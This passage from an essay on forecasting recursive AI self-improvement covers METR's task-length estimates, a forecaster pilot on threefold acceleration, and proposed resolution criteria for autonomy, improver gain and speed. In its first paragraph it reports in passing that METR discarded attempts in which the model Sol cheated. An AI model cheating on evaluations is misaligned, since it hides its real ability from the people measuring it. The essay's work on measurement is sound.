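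METR, which also tested Sol, agreed that it didn't meet the higher one. But one of the most widely used measures of AI's abilities no longer produced a useful estimate. After discarding attempts in which Sol cheated, METR (2026) estimated that it could complete tasks that take a person 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours (less than two days' work) to 11,400 hours (more than five years' work). Clark reports that Cotra thought it reasonable to expect tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. Although that forecast has a date and a clear unit, METR's result couldn't show whether Sol had already passed 100 hours.

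An RSI Index that outsiders could run would still be useful. A forecaster could give a 70% chance of a score above 80% by the end of 2027, and anyone could check the result. The forecast would cover only research skill, so it would need a second measure of whether that skill was speeding up the lab.

### METR's pilot with forecasters

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to write a criterion for speed in a small pilot study. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration (METR, 2025). The acceleration would count as threefold if, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" grew by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

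Effective compute accounts for both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Suppose it grew fourfold every year from 2018 to 2024, for a total of 4⁶, or about 4,100-fold. Progress "three times as fast" would fit that growth into two years, so effective compute would have to grow 64-fold a year instead of fourfold.

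The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, their medians moved to 20.5% and 18%, so such a result would remove most of the disagreement. They would learn little from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

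This is a sensible way to choose a test because it starts by asking people on both sides what would change their minds. But the groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. Experts gave a median chance above 18% to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap.

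METR found signs that participants understood the concepts differently despite the careful wording. Experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while superforecasters were split. The definition also relies on a theoretical panel of experts to compare the economic value of very different models, so somebody would have to assemble that panel before the forecast could be resolved. With 18 participants, the medians are only suggestive.

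### Three criteria that could resolve

Manifold has a stricter question about self-improvement itself, *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles*. One system must change its own training, architecture or inference pipeline (the process that runs the model) three times in a row, without human involvement, and gain at least 5% on a standard benchmark each time. The system must choose the type of change, and someone independent must verify the result.

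This excludes most loose claims, but the bar may be too low. Three gains of 5% would raise a score of 20% to 23%, or to 35% if the question means percentage points. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20% to 50% by rewriting its agents' harness. If a harness counts as part of the inference pipeline, a generous judge could say that the experiment met every condition except independent verification. Yet few readers would say that recursive self-improvement had arrived with that experiment.

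It would be clearer to ask separately about autonomy, the improver and speed. These drafts all use the end of 2027 as the deadline.

| Question | Resolves "yes" if | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A frontier model receives one instruction and trains a new model from scratch that beats it on an outside group's hidden tests. People do no other work and make no other choices or approvals until training ends. | Logs of every human action during the run; both models' scores; the computing power used |
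| Improver gain | A system revises its own method for improving AI. With the same starting model and budget, the revised method produces a positive average gain, clearly larger than the old method's, over at least 16 runs of each. | Frozen copies of both methods; the result and cost of every run; a record of who wrote the revision |
| Speed | One lab's models improve for 12 months at three times or more their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 2. | Scores and completion dates for all models, including unreleased ones; computing power for training and for experiments; staff numbers |

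A forecast about autonomy could define a "frontier model" as one of the top three on a named public index on the day the run starts. If the new model must start from scratch, a lightly adjusted copy of the old one wouldn't count as a successor. Permitting a single instruction means that the case Clark described to Axios would still count.

The figure of 16 runs comes from a standard calculation. If results vary between runs by about as much as the difference researchers hope to find, 16 runs of each method give them an 80% chance of detecting it. The budget for AIDE²'s ignition test covered only three runs of each method, so this criterion would be expensive to test even for a small system, though still the cheapest of the three criteria.

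The speed threshold is three because Anthropic is already too close to two. METR's estimates fell on both sides of two, so a judge using that threshold could reach either answer. If a future estimate of 3 had the same relative uncertainty as METR's main result, its interval would run from about 2.4 to 4.4, entirely above two. The data on experiments matter because a "yes" wouldn't show that progress was self-reinforcing. Tadepalli argues that more computing power for experiments may explain some of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

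A lab could meet any one of these criteria without the others. The forecaster who began with 60% for "recursive self-improvement" might give 20% for autonomy, 70% for improver gain and 35% for speed, and a judge could score each forecast.

Forecasters also have to name a judge and specify what happens if a company refuses to share its data. If the question then resolves to "no", a lab's secrecy would be enough to prove the sceptics right on paper, and if the question is voided, the forecast would go untested. An outside group with access to the company, as METR had, could give a verdict without publishing the confidential information behind it. Readers would have to trust the group, but they would know in advance how the question would be decided.

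### When a precise question is the wrong one

A serious objection to this is that people may end up measuring what is easy to score. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test that the institute considered a useful indicator for AI research. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

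A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems at the time, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had solved just one each, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. Taken alone, the scores look like five years of progress in a few weeks, but the new model had added two problems to the total that AI models had solved. The experts' forecasts were too slow on the question as written, but their mistake is much weaker evidence about AI research than the scores suggest.

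The AI Futures Project had the same problem when it used the length of tasks that AI can complete to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers, which is closer to what they want to know but much harder to measure.

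The draft criteria could also be met without the progress they are meant to detect. A lab could train models to do well on whichever index the speed question used, and a single successful successor might take so much computing power that no lab would build another that way. A vague question can stay closer to what people care about, and a panel of experts can consider things nobody thought to write down in advance. The panel's verdict will be more useful if its members also publish the measurements they relied on. A forecaster whose prediction is judged wrong can then see whether the AI fell short or the panel defined recursive self-improvement differently.
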